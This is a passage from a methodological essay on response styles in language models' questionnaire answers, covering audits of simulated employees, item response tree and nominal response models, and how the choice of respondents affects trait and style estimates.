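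GPT-4's value was higher than 89 percent of the human values, which is not statistically significant for a single respondent. The values of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were significant at p < 0.005. If the human values are roughly normally distributed around zero, 0.6 is about 1.2 human standard deviations and 1.5 is about 3.

The agree bias can be misleading when a questionnaire's scales have unequal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, as the IPIP scales do. For example, a respondent without any bias might average 4.5 after recoding on agreeableness, conscientiousness and intellect, and 3 on the other two traits. Across all 50 items, the forward-keyed answers would average 4.10 and the recoded reverse-keyed answers 3.69. The respondent would get an agree bias of 0.41, about two-thirds of GPT-4's value, purely because of an uneven personality profile. Calculating the bias separately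 for each trait and then averaging removes this error and requires no additional data.

### Two audits of simulated employees

The most detailed counts for current models come from two audits of language models as stand-ins for survey participants. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 37 models in August for *Plausible but Not Valid*. Their October audit, *Probable but Not Valid*, raised the number to 47 and added 14 "decision models", a new type of language model that returns a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of writing text.

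Both audits compare the models with 263 Lithuanian employees who filled in an online survey in March and April 2020. The survey has 68 items: 18 on work performance, 18 on attitudes toward change at work, 15 on engagement with such change, and 17 on engagement with work in general. The last 17 have seven answer options and the others have five. Thirteen items are reverse-keyed, five on attitudes toward change and eight on engagement with change.

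The researchers selected 100 of the employees and gave each model the employees' profiles one at a time. Each profile has eleven fields, including age, education, position and the intensity of recent changes at work. The model then answered as that employee. The generative models, which write their answers as text, received all 68 items in one prompt.

For acquiescence, the audits use the balanced index on the two scales with reverse-keyed items and express the difference from people in human standard deviations. The main results of the October audit, with a selection of the decision models, are:

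| | Acquiescence shift (human SDs) | Endpoint answers | Midpoint answers | Variation between respondents (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 263 people | 0 | 27% | 21% | 1.00 |
| Median of 47 generative models | +0.21 | 3% | 38% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6 Luna, written answers | +0.53 | 0% | 45% | 0.39 |
| GPT-6 Luna, probabilities | +1.48 | 2% | 27% | 0.32 |
| Mercury Decide | +0.78 | 13% | 33% | 0.59 |
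| Clef Omni | −0.27 | 2% | 31% | 0.44 |
| Solar Decide Flash | +3.54 | 20% | 35% | 0.35 |

Generative models barely differ from people in acquiescence. A shift of +0.21 would put the average simulated employee at about the 58th percentile of real employees. But the models use the scale very differently from people. Someone answering these items at random would choose an endpoint 37 percent of the time and the midpoint 19 percent of the time. People are fairly close to those rates, while the median generative model almost never chooses an endpoint.

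The last column of the table shows how much the answers to one item vary across employees, so it does not measure anyone's style. The August audit also reports the spread within a respondent, which averaged 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people. Even 0.79 overstates how much the models use the scale, because a respondent who always chose the midpoint would answer 3 on the fifty-one five-point items and 4 on the seventeen seven-point items, and would have a spread of 0.43.

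All 37 models in the August audit showed the compression, using the endpoints less and the midpoint more than people did, with a smaller spread. The acquiescence shift varied in direction, with 29 models leaning towards agreeing and 8 towards disagreeing. It ranged from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. All six Claude models leaned towards disagreeing and all five OpenAI models towards agreeing, although one of the five did so by only 0.07. Acquiescence therefore seems to depend on the developer. The style share cannot detect the compression, because it is common to all the models.

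Models can also answer differently from people and still show a small acquiescence shift. The median generative model agreed with forward-keyed items less than people did, by 1.20 human standard deviations, and with reverse-keyed items more than people did, by 1.40. These differences nearly cancel in the index. One would expect this pattern from respondents who move towards the middle on both kinds of item.

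The August audit illustrates why the index has to be balanced. Over all 68 items, most of which are forward-keyed, the models' average answer was 0.49 points lower than people's. The models would appear to tend to disagree on an unbalanced count, but they have a slight tendency to agree on the balanced index. The simulated employees were less enthusiastic about their work than the real ones, and an unbalanced count mixes that difference with response style.

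#### Is the compression a habit?

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė instructed the generative models to use the full range of the scale and to avoid socially desirable answers, because several models had mostly chosen the middle of the scale in pilot runs. The compression in the table remained despite these instructions.

The pattern may still not be a response style, because a model that knows eleven facts about an employee has to guess how that employee would answer, and a cautious guess is usually close to the average. The profiles help little with that guess. In the October audit, a regression on the same profile fields, fitted to 163 other employees, predicted a person's answers only 1.0 percent better than those employees' answer frequencies did.

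The regression has no response style, but rounding its cautious guesses to single answers was enough to make them look unlike people's. The rounded answers had a distribution with a similarity to people's of 0.64, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.75 for the median generative model. When the researchers instead drew answers at random from the regression's predicted probabilities, the similarity rose to 0.99.

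The same problem affects the decision models. The audit's default method averages the scale points, weighted by the returned probabilities, and rounds the result to the nearest scale point. If a model gives options 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the average is 3, and the method records a midpoint answer even though the model put 60 percent of the probability on the endpoints. The endpoint shares of decision models therefore depend partly on this method.

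A style index can depend heavily on how answers are collected. GPT-6 Luna was the only model the audit tested with both written answers and probabilities. Its acquiescence shift was 0.53 with written answers and 1.48 with probabilities, and its midpoint share was 45 percent and 27 percent, respectively. However, the prompts also differed, and the researchers could not confirm that both services ran the same model.

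The acquiescence figures for the decision models need similar caution. In seven of the 14 models, including GPT-6 Luna, most or almost all of the shift came from reverse-keyed items, which suggests misreading of those items more than a tendency to agree with everything.

Newer generative models show no sign of being less compressed. The 11 released after the August audit had a median endpoint share of 2 percent, compared with 4 percent for the 36 older ones, and their simulated employees varied less. Neither difference remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

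#### The score of a constant midpoint

Compression can make a model look more similar to people than it is. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models 47 questions from the European Social Survey and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people. To score alignment on each question, they divided the distance between the model's answer and the person's by the number of answer options, then subtracted the result from 1. The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75.

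A useful baseline for such a score is a respondent who always chooses the midpoint. On a five-point question, this respondent is never more than two points away from anyone and scores at least 0.6. If people's answers are spread evenly over the five options, the average score is 0.76, and on scales with six or eleven options it is about 0.75. Real answers are not spread evenly, so the baseline depends on the survey, but a respondent who chose the midpoint every time without reading the questions could plausibly match the best of the ten models.

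That best model was Claude Opus 4.7, which in the Lithuanian data chose the midpoint 23 percentage points more often than people did. For GPT-5.5, which was among the lowest in alignment, the difference was 17 points. Two models on two different surveys are weak evidence, but they illustrate why an alignment score should be reported with a midpoint baseline. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė include such a baseline. Their similarity score also accounts for correlations between items, and a constant midpoint scores only 0.099 on it, compared with 0.81 for the best language model.

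### An acquiescence index that measured content

The first version of the August audit reported much more acquiescence than the corrected version because its index subtracted the reverse mean from the forward mean instead of adding the two. For GPT-5.4-mini, the published shift was +1.29, and the corrected value is +0.21.

Inserting the forward and reverse means from the random-intercept model shows what this does:

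F − R = (θ + b) − (2m − θ + b) = 2(θ − m)

The bias b cancels out, leaving twice the distance of the trait from the midpoint. The index is labelled acquiescence, but a respondent who answers 5 to everything gets 0, while one who carefully answers 5 to every statement in favour of change and 1 to every statement against it gets 4, the highest possible score.

A second error made the comparison with people meaningless. The data file contained people's answers to reverse-keyed items after recoding, but the models' answers before recoding. For people, the same subtraction therefore gave F − (6 − R), which is the agree bias, so the published shift compared people's tendency to agree with the models' attitudes toward change. When the researchers reproduced both errors for GPT-5.4-mini, they got +1.28, almost exactly the published value.

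The October audit documents the mistake and renames the old index the "keying gap", which is still useful because it measures how clearly a respondent distinguishes the two kinds of item. The gap is 2.00 for people and 1.20 for the median generative model. The endpoint and midpoint shares did not change, since they do not depend on recoding. The abstract of the revised August paper still gives an average acquiescence shift of +0.84, but its results section gives +0.24.

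One item with an obvious answer is enough to reveal this kind of recoding error. On "I usually resist new ideas", the employees averaged 1.86 before recoding and 4.14 after, and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.97. Comparing 4.14 with 1.97 would suggest that the employees and the model disagree strongly, when they gave nearly the same answer.

### Are the items unrelated enough?

The items in the audits are not heterogeneous by Greenleaf's standard. All 68 are about work, and the 33 used to compute the acquiescence index are all about change at work. After recoding, the average correlation between two items was 0.22 among people and 0.36 in the median generative model.

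For acquiescence, having items keyed in both directions partly corrects for this, because attitudes toward change largely cancel. The endpoint share has no similar correction. An employee who loves the job may honestly choose the top option on all 17 work engagement items, a quarter of the survey. Some of the gap between 27 and 3 percent could therefore reflect real enthusiasm that the models failed to reproduce. The gap is so large and so consistent across models that some of it would probably remain on unrelated items, but how much is unknown.

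Some existing data would allow a better test. The European Social Survey questions cover a wider range of topics, although 21 of the 47 come from a single questionnaire on personal values. A researcher could also take one or two items from each of the 45 questionnaires that Plisiecki and colleagues used, rescale the answers to a common range and calculate all four indices. The word ratings by Kriegmair and Wulff are more varied still, but rating a word differs from agreeing with a statement.

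Collecting new answers would also be easy. Extra items make a questionnaire longer and more tiring for people, which is a major reason why researchers resort to trait items, but with language models they cost very little. In the October audit, the answers of 14 decision models to 68 items for 100 profiles each cost $1.27 in total.

It is harder to know which items are unrelated for a language model. The results of Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that a model's readiness to endorse statements about inner experience can affect its answers to many different questionnaires. A model that denies having feelings may reject both "Am relaxed most of the time" and "Get stressed out easily". Over many such items, a consistent position on one topic would look like a general tendency to disagree. Researchers would therefore need to choose items that are uncorrelated in language models' answers, since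 a list that works for people may not work for models.

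## Item response trees for midpoint and extreme answers

An employee who loves the job and one who simply prefers the ends of the scale can give the same number of endpoint answers. Researchers tell them apart with item response trees, which split each rating into a sequence of yes-or-no decisions, each with its own latent variable. Böckenholt introduced these models in 2012, and *IRTrees* (De Boeck and Partchev, 2012) showed that general-purpose regression software can estimate many of them.

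### Three decisions in one rating

In the usual tree for a five-point item, the respondent either chooses the midpoint or takes a side. A respondent who takes a side then agrees or disagrees, and finally gives the extreme or the moderate answer on that side. Each decision becomes a pseudo-item, which is 1 for yes, 0 for no, and missing if the respondent never reached the decision:

| Answer | Midpoint? | Agree? | Extreme? |
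|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | missing | missing |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every pseudo-item has its own item response model, with its own person parameter and its own item parameter. In the simplest version, the probabilities of a yes for respondent i on item j are

midpoint: M = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ψ_i − β_1j)))

agreement: A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − β_2j)))

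extremity: E = 1 / (1 + e^(−(η_i − β_3j)))

where ψ_i is the respondent's midpoint style, θ_i the trait and η_i the extreme style. Multiplying along the branches gives the probability of each answer:

- P(1) = (1 − M) × (1 − A) × E
- P(2) = (1 − M) × (1 − A) × (1 − E)
- P(3) = M
- P(4) = (1 − M) × A × (1 − E)
- P(5) = (1 − M) × A × E

Suppose a respondent's probabilities of answering 1 to 5 are 0.05, 0.15, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. The midpoint probability M is 0.40. The two agreeing answers account for 0.40 of the remaining 0.60, so A is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. Extremity is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 on the agreeing side and 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 on the disagreeing side. Multiplying 0.60 × 0.67 × 0.25 recovers the 0.10 probability of answering 5.

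Any distribution over five response options can be written as a tree. Five probabilities that add up to 1 have four free parameters, and so does the tree if the probability of an extreme answer can differ between the two sides of the midpoint. Describing a single distribution as a tree therefore explains nothing. The model is testable only because the same person parameter must hold across many items.

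For example, if Anna's extremity on one item is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.50, her odds of an extreme answer are 1 to 3 and his are 1 to 1, three times as high. The equations require his odds to be three times hers on every item. Where Anna's extremity is 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9), Ben's should therefore be 0.25 (odds of 1 to 3). If Ben's is also 0.10, then he and Anna differ in how they react to particular statements, and a single extreme style does not describe the difference.

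This basic tree does not model acquiescence. Recoding reverse-keyed items leaves the midpoint and extremity pseudo-items unchanged but flips the agreement pseudo-item, which hides a habit of agreeing just as it does in an ordinary score. To keep that habit visible, a researcher can leave the answers raw and add the shift b_i from the random-intercept model to the agreement equation. The trait's coefficient is then positive for forward-keyed items and negative for reverse-keyed ones.

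The basic tree also lets the trait influence only agreement. *What is an Ordinal Latent Trait Model?* (2019) points out that the answers are then no longer ordered with respect to the trait. "Strongly agree" indicates no more of the trait than "agree" does, and a very outgoing person with little tendency to give extreme answers will mostly answer "agree". De Boeck and Partchev suggest checking whether this restriction is realistic by comparing a tree with one latent variable for all decisions to a tree with several.

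The midpoint decision has a similar problem. A moderately sociable person may choose 3 for "Start conversations" because it is the accurate answer. Merhof and Meiser therefore developed trees in which the probability of a midpoint answer can peak when the respondent's trait level is close to the item's position and fall on both sides. This could matter a great deal for language models, because the trait estimates of Meyer and colleagues cluster near the midpoint, and a tree that leaves out the trait's effect on midpoint answers would attribute all those 3s to style.

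### Style as a bonus for certain answers

The main alternative to a tree keeps the rating as a single choice among all five answers. It builds on the partial credit model, which compares neighbouring answers: the more of the trait a respondent has, the more likely a 4 becomes relative to a 3, or a 5 relative to a 4. A response style then adds a bonus to certain answers. With the answers numbered k = 0 to 4,

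P(k) = exp(a_j k θ_i + s_k η_i + d_jk) / (sum of the same expression over all five answers)

Here a_j is the item's loading on the trait and d_jk is the general popularity of answer k on that item. The researcher fixes the scoring weights s_k in advance. The weights for extreme responding are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, so a positive η_i makes both endpoints more likely. For midpoint responding, a second style variable gets the weights 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Without style variables, the formula is the generalized partial credit model.

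*A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models* (Tutz, 2020) derives the partial credit model from the nominal response model, which was made for answer options without a fixed order. The version with style weights is therefore called the multidimensional nominal response model.

A tree and a set of scoring weights can both represent extreme responding, but they draw the additional endpoint answers from different response categories. For example, a respondent might answer 1 to 5 with probabilities of 4, 16, 20, 30 and 30 percent. The second row below shows the result of tripling the odds of an extreme answer at the tree's last decision. The third row shows the result of tripling the weight of both endpoints in the nominal model.

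| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Agreeing share of non-midpoint answers | Ratio of 5s to 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.0% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 75% | 7.5 |
| Tree | 8.6% | 11.4% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 75% | 5.3 |
| Scoring weights | 7.1% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 17.9% | 53.6% | 81% | 7.5 |

In the tree, a stronger extreme style moves answers only from 2 to 1 and from 4 to 5, so the midpoint share and the balance between agreement and disagreement do not change. With scoring weights, it reduces the shares of 2, 3 and 4 by the same proportion and increases the shares of 1 and 5. Total agreement rises because this respondent already had far more 5s than 1s. The ratio of 5s to 1s stays fixed with scoring weights but changes in the tree.

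*Correcting for Extreme Response Style* (Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues, 2023) described these differences for four-point items and simulated groups of respondents with different average extreme styles. The two models could lead to drastically different conclusions about whether the groups differed in the trait, and by how much. Language models and people also differ in average extreme style, since most language models rarely choose an endpoint. A researcher who wants to know whether simulated employees are less enthusiastic than real ones after correcting for style could therefore get different answers from a tree and from scoring weights.

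In human data, the tree usually fits better than the nominal model. In data from the international PISA school surveys, *How Extreme Is It Anyways?* found that even a tree without an extra slope parameter was preferable in about 75 percent of cases. But a better fit does not necessarily make the trait estimates more valid. *Validity of Three IRT Models* (Zhang and Wang, 2020) compared both models with a third that sorts respondents into classes, using outside measures of content and style as criteria. In all three models, the trait estimates correlated moderately with the content measure and not with the style measures.

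The number of response styles is also uncertain. The tree above treats midpoint and extreme responding as separate latent variables, but they could instead be opposite poles of a single dimension. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles* examines whether researchers can tell these two models apart. A single dimension seems plausible for language models, because few endpoint answers and many midpoint answers occurred together in the audits of simulated employees.

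### When extremity absorbs the trait

In a sample where nearly everyone agrees with the items, the last decision in the tree is mostly a choice between 4 and 5. People with more of the trait will choose 5 more often. If the tree lets only the extreme style influence that choice, the style estimate will partly reflect the trait.

Merhof (2024), in *Improving the Measurement and Understanding of Response Process Heterogeneity by IRTree Modeling*, calls this mimicry and summarizes simulations of it that she ran with Böhm and Meiser. Mimicry occurred only when both answers were distributed unevenly around the midpoint and the tree understated the trait's influence on extreme answers. In one real data set, a simple tree estimated the variance of the extreme response style at 5.74 and its correlation with the trait at 0.41. Another analysis indicated that the true values were closer to 4.02 and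 0.19.

The remedy is to put the trait into the extremity decision as well, with opposite signs on the two sides:

extreme, given agreement: 1 / (1 + e^(−(η_i + αθ_i − β_3j)))

extreme, given disagreement: 1 / (1 + e^(−(η_i − αθ_i − β_4j)))

In the extended tree, more of the trait makes a 5 more likely among agreeing answers and a 1 less likely among disagreeing ones, while the extreme style makes both more likely. In the simulations, this tree also did well when the trait had no influence on extremity, because it estimated no such influence. The simple trees still ranked respondents on the trait almost correctly. Mimicry therefore matters little if the aim is only to correct trait scores, but it can invalidate a description of the styles.

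Studies of language models are likely to meet the conditions for mimicry. If further training pushes models towards socially desirable answers, as the results of Zierahn and colleagues suggest, most recoded answers will lie on the favourable side of the scale. A simple tree could then make friendlier models appear to have a stronger extreme style. Endpoint counts can have the same problem, which Falk and Ju (2020) illustrate with real data in *Estimation of Response Styles Using the Multidimensional Nominal Response Model*.

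#### Little data for the last decision

Every midpoint answer removes a respondent from the later decisions, so a tree has the least data for estimating extreme style. Alarcon and colleagues (2023), in *A Monte Carlo study of IRTree models' ability to recover item parameters*, tested how much this matters by simulating answers from a five-point tree with known parameters and then trying to recover them. The simulations used 500 to 5,000 respondents and 10 to 20 items. The typical error in the item difficulties was 0.09 for the midpoint decision, 0.93 for agreement and 3.13 for extremity.

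The missing pseudo-items that Alarcon and colleagues suspect are a doubtful explanation for the poor recovery. If too little data were the cause, the problem should be much smaller with 5,000 respondents than with 500, but the position of the decision in the tree mattered far more than the sample size. The average difficulty at the extremity decision was 1.58 in the simulated data and −1.74 in the estimates. A reversed sign with very small standard errors looks more like a mismatch between two definitions of difficulty than a shortage of answers. Merhof and Meiser report excellent recovery in simulations of their own trees.

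Extreme answers could be very scarce in language model data. In *Probable but Not Valid*, only 2.4 percent of GPT-5.4-mini's answers were at an endpoint. With 100 simulated employees and 68 items, that is about 163 of 6,800 answers, or an average of 2.4 per item. If nobody gives an extreme answer to an item, the data cannot provide a finite estimate of how hard it is to elicit one.

Unused answer options can also cause a mistake in the nominal model. Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026), in *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, fitted both kinds of model to 477 people's answers to eight six-point items, and nobody had chosen the lowest option on one item. Their software, mirt, treats the lowest answer that occurs in the data as the bottom of the scale. Unless the researcher adjusts the scoring weights, the model therefore counts 2, rather than 1, as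 the extreme low answer on that item. With language models, the same problem could affect most items.

#### Styles that change with the questionnaire

Both models usually assume that a respondent has the same extreme style throughout. Schoenmakers and colleagues cite findings that the style depends on the endpoint labels, the visual distance between the options and whether the options are arranged horizontally or vertically. An estimate from one questionnaire may therefore not apply to another.

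A response style can also change during a questionnaire, for example because tired people rely more on habit. Merhof describes trees in which the influence of trait and style varies with an item's position. In her application, some decisions showed more systematic change over the questionnaire than others.

Language models do not get tired, but their earlier answers may influence later ones when the items share a conversation or a prompt. A tree with position effects could measure that influence. The effect should disappear if each item is asked in a new conversation, a check that is impossible with people.

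### Declining first, ideology second

No published study appears to have fitted a tree of midpoint, agreement and extremity decisions to language models' questionnaire answers. Several studies have used the graded response model, which places ordered thresholds along a trait and has no separate variable for style. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) fits it to personality ratings. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to models that grade other texts and estimates separate thresholds for each version of the prompt. Top grades can therefore be more common under one version than another, which is close to a response style that belongs to the prompt.

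*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) uses the model closest to an item response tree. It separates declining to answer from the position taken. De Boeck and Partchev had described the same structure for ability tests, where the first step is whether the person answers and the second is whether the answer is correct. Their model gives each person both an ability and a tendency to omit answers, and estimates how the two are related.

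Wachter and colleagues wrote 105 statements on American economic and social issues, such as taxation, abortion and gun ownership, and revised them after review by eight experts and peers. They tested GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama-3.2-1B, each in its original form and in two versions they trained further on liberal or conservative material. Each of the six models responded to every statement 105 times in its own words. Another language model, Mistral-Small, classified each response as strongly agreeing, agreeing, disagreeing, strongly disagreeing or preferring not to answer.

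Wachter and colleagues omitted a midpoint because they consider its meaning ambiguous and argue that a neutral option is not the same as an option to decline.

The first stage of their analysis is a two-parameter item response model for declining, with a difficulty and a loading for each statement. The second stage applies a generalized partial credit model to the remaining answers, with conservative positions at one end and liberal positions at the other. The unmodified models declined far more often than the others:

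| Model | Responses classified as declining |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, unmodified | 92.55% |
| GPT-3.5, liberal training | 0.42% |
| GPT-3.5, conservative training | 1.66% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, unmodified | 55.02% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, liberal training | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, conservative training | 12.56% |

On the ideology scale, the unmodified Llama scored between its liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are far less ideological than earlier studies claimed, and that those studies overstated the models' ideology by forcing them to choose a position.

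The rates at which the models declined to take a position support the point about forced choices. When GPT-3.5 could respond freely, it took a position on only about eight of the 105 statements per run, whereas an ordinary agreement scale would have recorded one on all of them. The second stage can use only those eight or so responses. Because they come from statements on which the model took a position without being forced to, they are weak evidence about the positions it would take on the rest. Both models are also old and one is very small, so we can infer little about current models from these rates.

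The results of the statistical modeling are less secure than the rates. The 630 responses to each statement come from only six models, and the researchers created the largest differences among them through training. The first-stage score therefore mainly distinguishes unmodified models from retrained ones. Wachter and colleagues also estimated the two stages separately. A joint model could have shown whether runs that declined more often also leaned in a particular direction when they did answer.

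The paper's equations also contain two errors. The denominators have 1 − exp(...) where a logistic model has 1 + exp(...). The second-stage formula gives the probability of moving one step further up the scale, as in a sequential model, whereas a partial credit model compares two neighbouring answers. The analysis used standard software, so the errors are probably confined to the text.

A researcher could easily extend the design into a full tree, because the four answer categories already contain an agreement decision and an extremity decision. This would only require recoding the existing data, not asking the models anything new. A tree for ordinary questionnaires would first need a decision about whether to decline, then one about whether to choose the midpoint. Without the decision about declining, a model that would decline if it could may choose 3 as the closest option, and the tree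 would attribute that answer to a midpoint style.

### Probabilities in place of single answers

A person gives one answer to an item, so a researcher sees only one path through the tree. With a language model's probability for every answer, the researcher can calculate the probability of every branch. In the first example, the researcher gets an agreement probability of 0.67 and an extremity of 0.25, even though the most likely answer is 3. If a person answered 3, both pseudo-items would be missing.

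Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, developed a way to use such probabilities in item response models. In the knowledge tests they worked with, some models give a probability for the correct option, and others give only an answer, scored right or wrong. Their method treats the probability as a fractional response, so that 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a correct answer. Both kinds of data enter the same estimation formula.

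The same idea would work for a tree. Estimation looks for parameters that make the observed answers likely. With probabilities instead of a single answer, the quantity to maximize is the average log probability, weighted by the probabilities the language model gave. For the first example, the product rule splits it into three parts:

0.40 log M + 0.60 log(1 − M)

+ 0.40 log A + 0.20 log(1 − A)

+ 0.15 log E + 0.45 log(1 − E)

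The numbers in front of the logarithms are fractional pseudo-items. The midpoint decision has a total weight of 1, while the agreement and extremity decisions each have a weight of 0.60, the probability of reaching them. A distribution with 98 percent on the midpoint would still inform the later decisions, but with a weight of only 0.02.

Full distributions would help most with rare endpoint answers, because a model may never write a 5 and still give it a probability of 0.02 on one item and 0.001 on another. Full distributions would also allow a stricter test of the tree. With single answers, a researcher can check only roughly whether Ben's odds of an extreme answer are three times Anna's on every item. If Ben and Anna were language models, the researcher could compare their exact odds on each item, and differences between items could not be due to chance in sampling a single answer.

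Takayama and Shimizu emphasize that measuring each model's answers more precisely does not increase the number of respondents. Repeated queries to one model reduce noise, but the item parameters still depend on how many different models the sample contains. Takayama and Shimizu also cite a study in which GPT-4 Turbo returned different probabilities for identical queries, even at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. Some providers do not reveal probabilities at all. For models that reason before answering, the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning, so it is not available as a simple next-token probability.

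There is also evidence that option probabilities can be worse data than plain answers. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge, fitted item response models to both option probabilities and answers scored right or wrong. The models fitted to scored answers predicted held-out responses better under both estimation methods, possibly because the probabilities were noisy and poorly calibrated.

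In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding respondents with probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding respondents with plain answers. But the simulations assumed that both kinds of data have the same average and that probabilities vary less. When they combined real data from two leaderboards, Takayama and Shimizu found systematic shifts in ability between the two testing procedures.

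Both studies concern correct answers, so the question remains open for ratings. First-token probabilities had low stability in the comparison by Ahnert and colleagues, which is a reason for caution. The decision models in *Probable but Not Valid* may be a better starting point because they are built to return a probability for each scale point. Fourteen models, 100 profiles and 68 items give 95,200 distributions, enough for a first trial of the tree.

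### Stages in a single token

Researchers disagree about whether a tree has to describe steps that actually happen. De Boeck and Partchev write that it assumes a sequential process, whether visible or hidden. Merhof and Meiser regard the sequence as logical and not necessarily temporal. In their view, extremity depends on agreement because "strongly" must apply to either "agree" or "disagree", even if a person decides on agreement and extremity at the same time.

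When a language model answers with a single digit, it produces the answer in one step rather than through the successive decisions in a tree. The model computes a score for every possible token, takes the exponential of each score, and divides each exponential by their sum to get probabilities. The nominal model has the same form. An extreme response style would be a constant that raises the scores of 1 and 5 on every item.

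That resemblance does not prove the tree wrong, because any distribution can be rewritten as a tree. An experiment could be more informative. Suppose a model starts with the distribution in the table above, with 20 percent of its probability on the midpoint, and a researcher adds an instruction to use the ends of the scale more often. The midpoint should stay at 20 percent if extremity is a separate decision, but it should fall if the instruction adds a bonus to the endpoints, to about 12 percent if the bonus triples their weight. If the midpoint probability stayed the same across many items, the tree would be a useful description regardless of how the model computes its answers.

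A change in sampling temperature can look like a change in response style. A temperature of 2 halves all the scores before they are converted to probabilities, which changes a distribution of 5, 15, 40, 30 and 10 percent to 11, 18, 30, 26 and 15 percent. In the tree, the midpoint probability falls from 0.40 to 0.30, extremity rises from 0.25 to 0.37, and agreement falls from 0.67 to 0.59. A researcher unaware of the setting might report a stronger extreme style, a weaker midpoint style and a lower trait, although the model and the item are the same.

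Verbal labels do produce stages, but in a different order. A model that writes "Strongly agree" generates "Strongly" before "agree", so extremity comes before direction. The probability of the answer is the probability of "Strongly" multiplied by the probability of "agree" given "Strongly". A tree that follows the text would first separate "Neither", "Strongly", "Agree" and "Disagree", and then split the "Strongly" answers into agreement and disagreement.

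Researchers can also ask about each stage separately. De Boeck and Partchev describe a questionnaire in which people first choose between two statements and then indicate whether their choice is "sort of true" or "really true". A researcher could similarly ask a language model, in separate questions, whether it has a view, whether it agrees, and how strongly. Multiplying the probabilities from the three questions gives a predicted distribution over the five answers, which the researcher could compare with the distribution from the rating scale. A close match across many items would justify describing the rating as three decisions, while a poor match would mean that the staged questions and the rating scale measure different things.

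## What counts as a respondent

Response-style models estimate how much respondents differ in trait and in style, so their results depend on who the respondents are. This is obvious in a survey of people but less clear for language models. Sühr and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little, or a population from which each prompt draws an individual. Researchers have worked with both views, and have obtained respondents by testing many models, giving one model many personas, or running one model many times. Trait variance and style variance mean something different in each case.

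### Each model as one respondent

Meyer and colleagues counted each of their 56 models as one respondent. Trait variance therefore measures how much the models differ in a trait such as extraversion, and style variance measures how much they differ in their tendency to agree or disagree.

The error term has a less familiar meaning for a language model. A person's answer depends partly on mood and attention, so the error would be different if they answered again next week. A language model at temperature zero should give the same answer every time. The "noise" in Meyer and colleagues' equation is therefore the model's fixed reaction to a particular item that its trait and bias don't explain. For example, a model might always reject "I like to go to parties" because it has no body. Repeating the questionnaire would not average out such reactions, but asking about extraversion in many different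 ways would.

Factor models and item response models also assume that answers are independent given the latent variables. Once a researcher knows a respondent's trait and style, one answer should not help predict another. Asking each item in a fresh conversation prevents one answer from influencing the next, but it doesn't guarantee this independence, because a model can show the same quirk in its answers to a whole group of items.

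Plisiecki and colleagues sent every item in a separate request and still found one dimension shared across 45 questionnaires. When they asked the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less with each other, especially on some items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave items more weight the more this disagreement fell had a correlation of 0.86 with the shared dimension. So two items about feelings can have related errors even in separate conversations, because the answers to both depend on whether the model claims to have feelings.

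### One model playing many people

When one model plays many personas, the trait variance comes from the persona text. The style variance is how much the model's tendency to agree varies between personas. A tendency that is equally strong under every persona shifts all the averages but adds nothing to the variance.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how strongly the profile text determines the answers. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini profiles of 14,000 European Social Survey participants and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as each participant. The profile explained 19 percent of the variance in people's own answers and, in the same units, 62 percent with Gemini and 47 percent with GPT-5-mini. Repeated runs added only 12 percent of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained in people, too little to restore the missing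 individual differences.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined answers to one item, "I don't like changes", across 20 runs for each of 30 employee profiles in 31 models. Repeated answers for the same profile had an average standard deviation of 0.21 points. The average answers for different profiles had a standard deviation of 0.55, compared with 0.83 among the employees themselves.

The differences between profiles also barely matched the differences between the real employees. A profile's average answer correlated at 0.05 with the real employee's answer, but at −0.72 with the profile's rating of how relevant the changes at work were to the employee. Among all the employees, answers correlated with relevance at −0.14. One woman who had reported low relevance answered 3, while Gemini 3 Flash, playing her, gave a 5 twelve times and a 4 eight times. A factor model would count such differences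 as trait variance, but they mostly reflect how the models interpret one line of the profile.

The error term now combines sampling noise with fixed reactions to particular combinations of persona and item. The sampling noise is small. In 23 of the 31 models, scores were at least as repeatable as those published for people who take a questionnaire twice. That comparison favours the models, though, because people can change between sessions, while the models receive an identical prompt each time.

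Independence is also harder to defend here, because every conversation contains the same persona. Two answers that depend on the same line of the profile will be related beyond what a general trait explains. Suchecki and Florès found that the part of the profile closest in meaning to a question tends to dominate the answer. They also estimated that the models' answers to the 15 questions varied along about five effective dimensions, while people's varied along nearly ten. In the audits by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, one prompt contained all 68 items, so earlier answers could also influence later ones.

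### One model sampled many times

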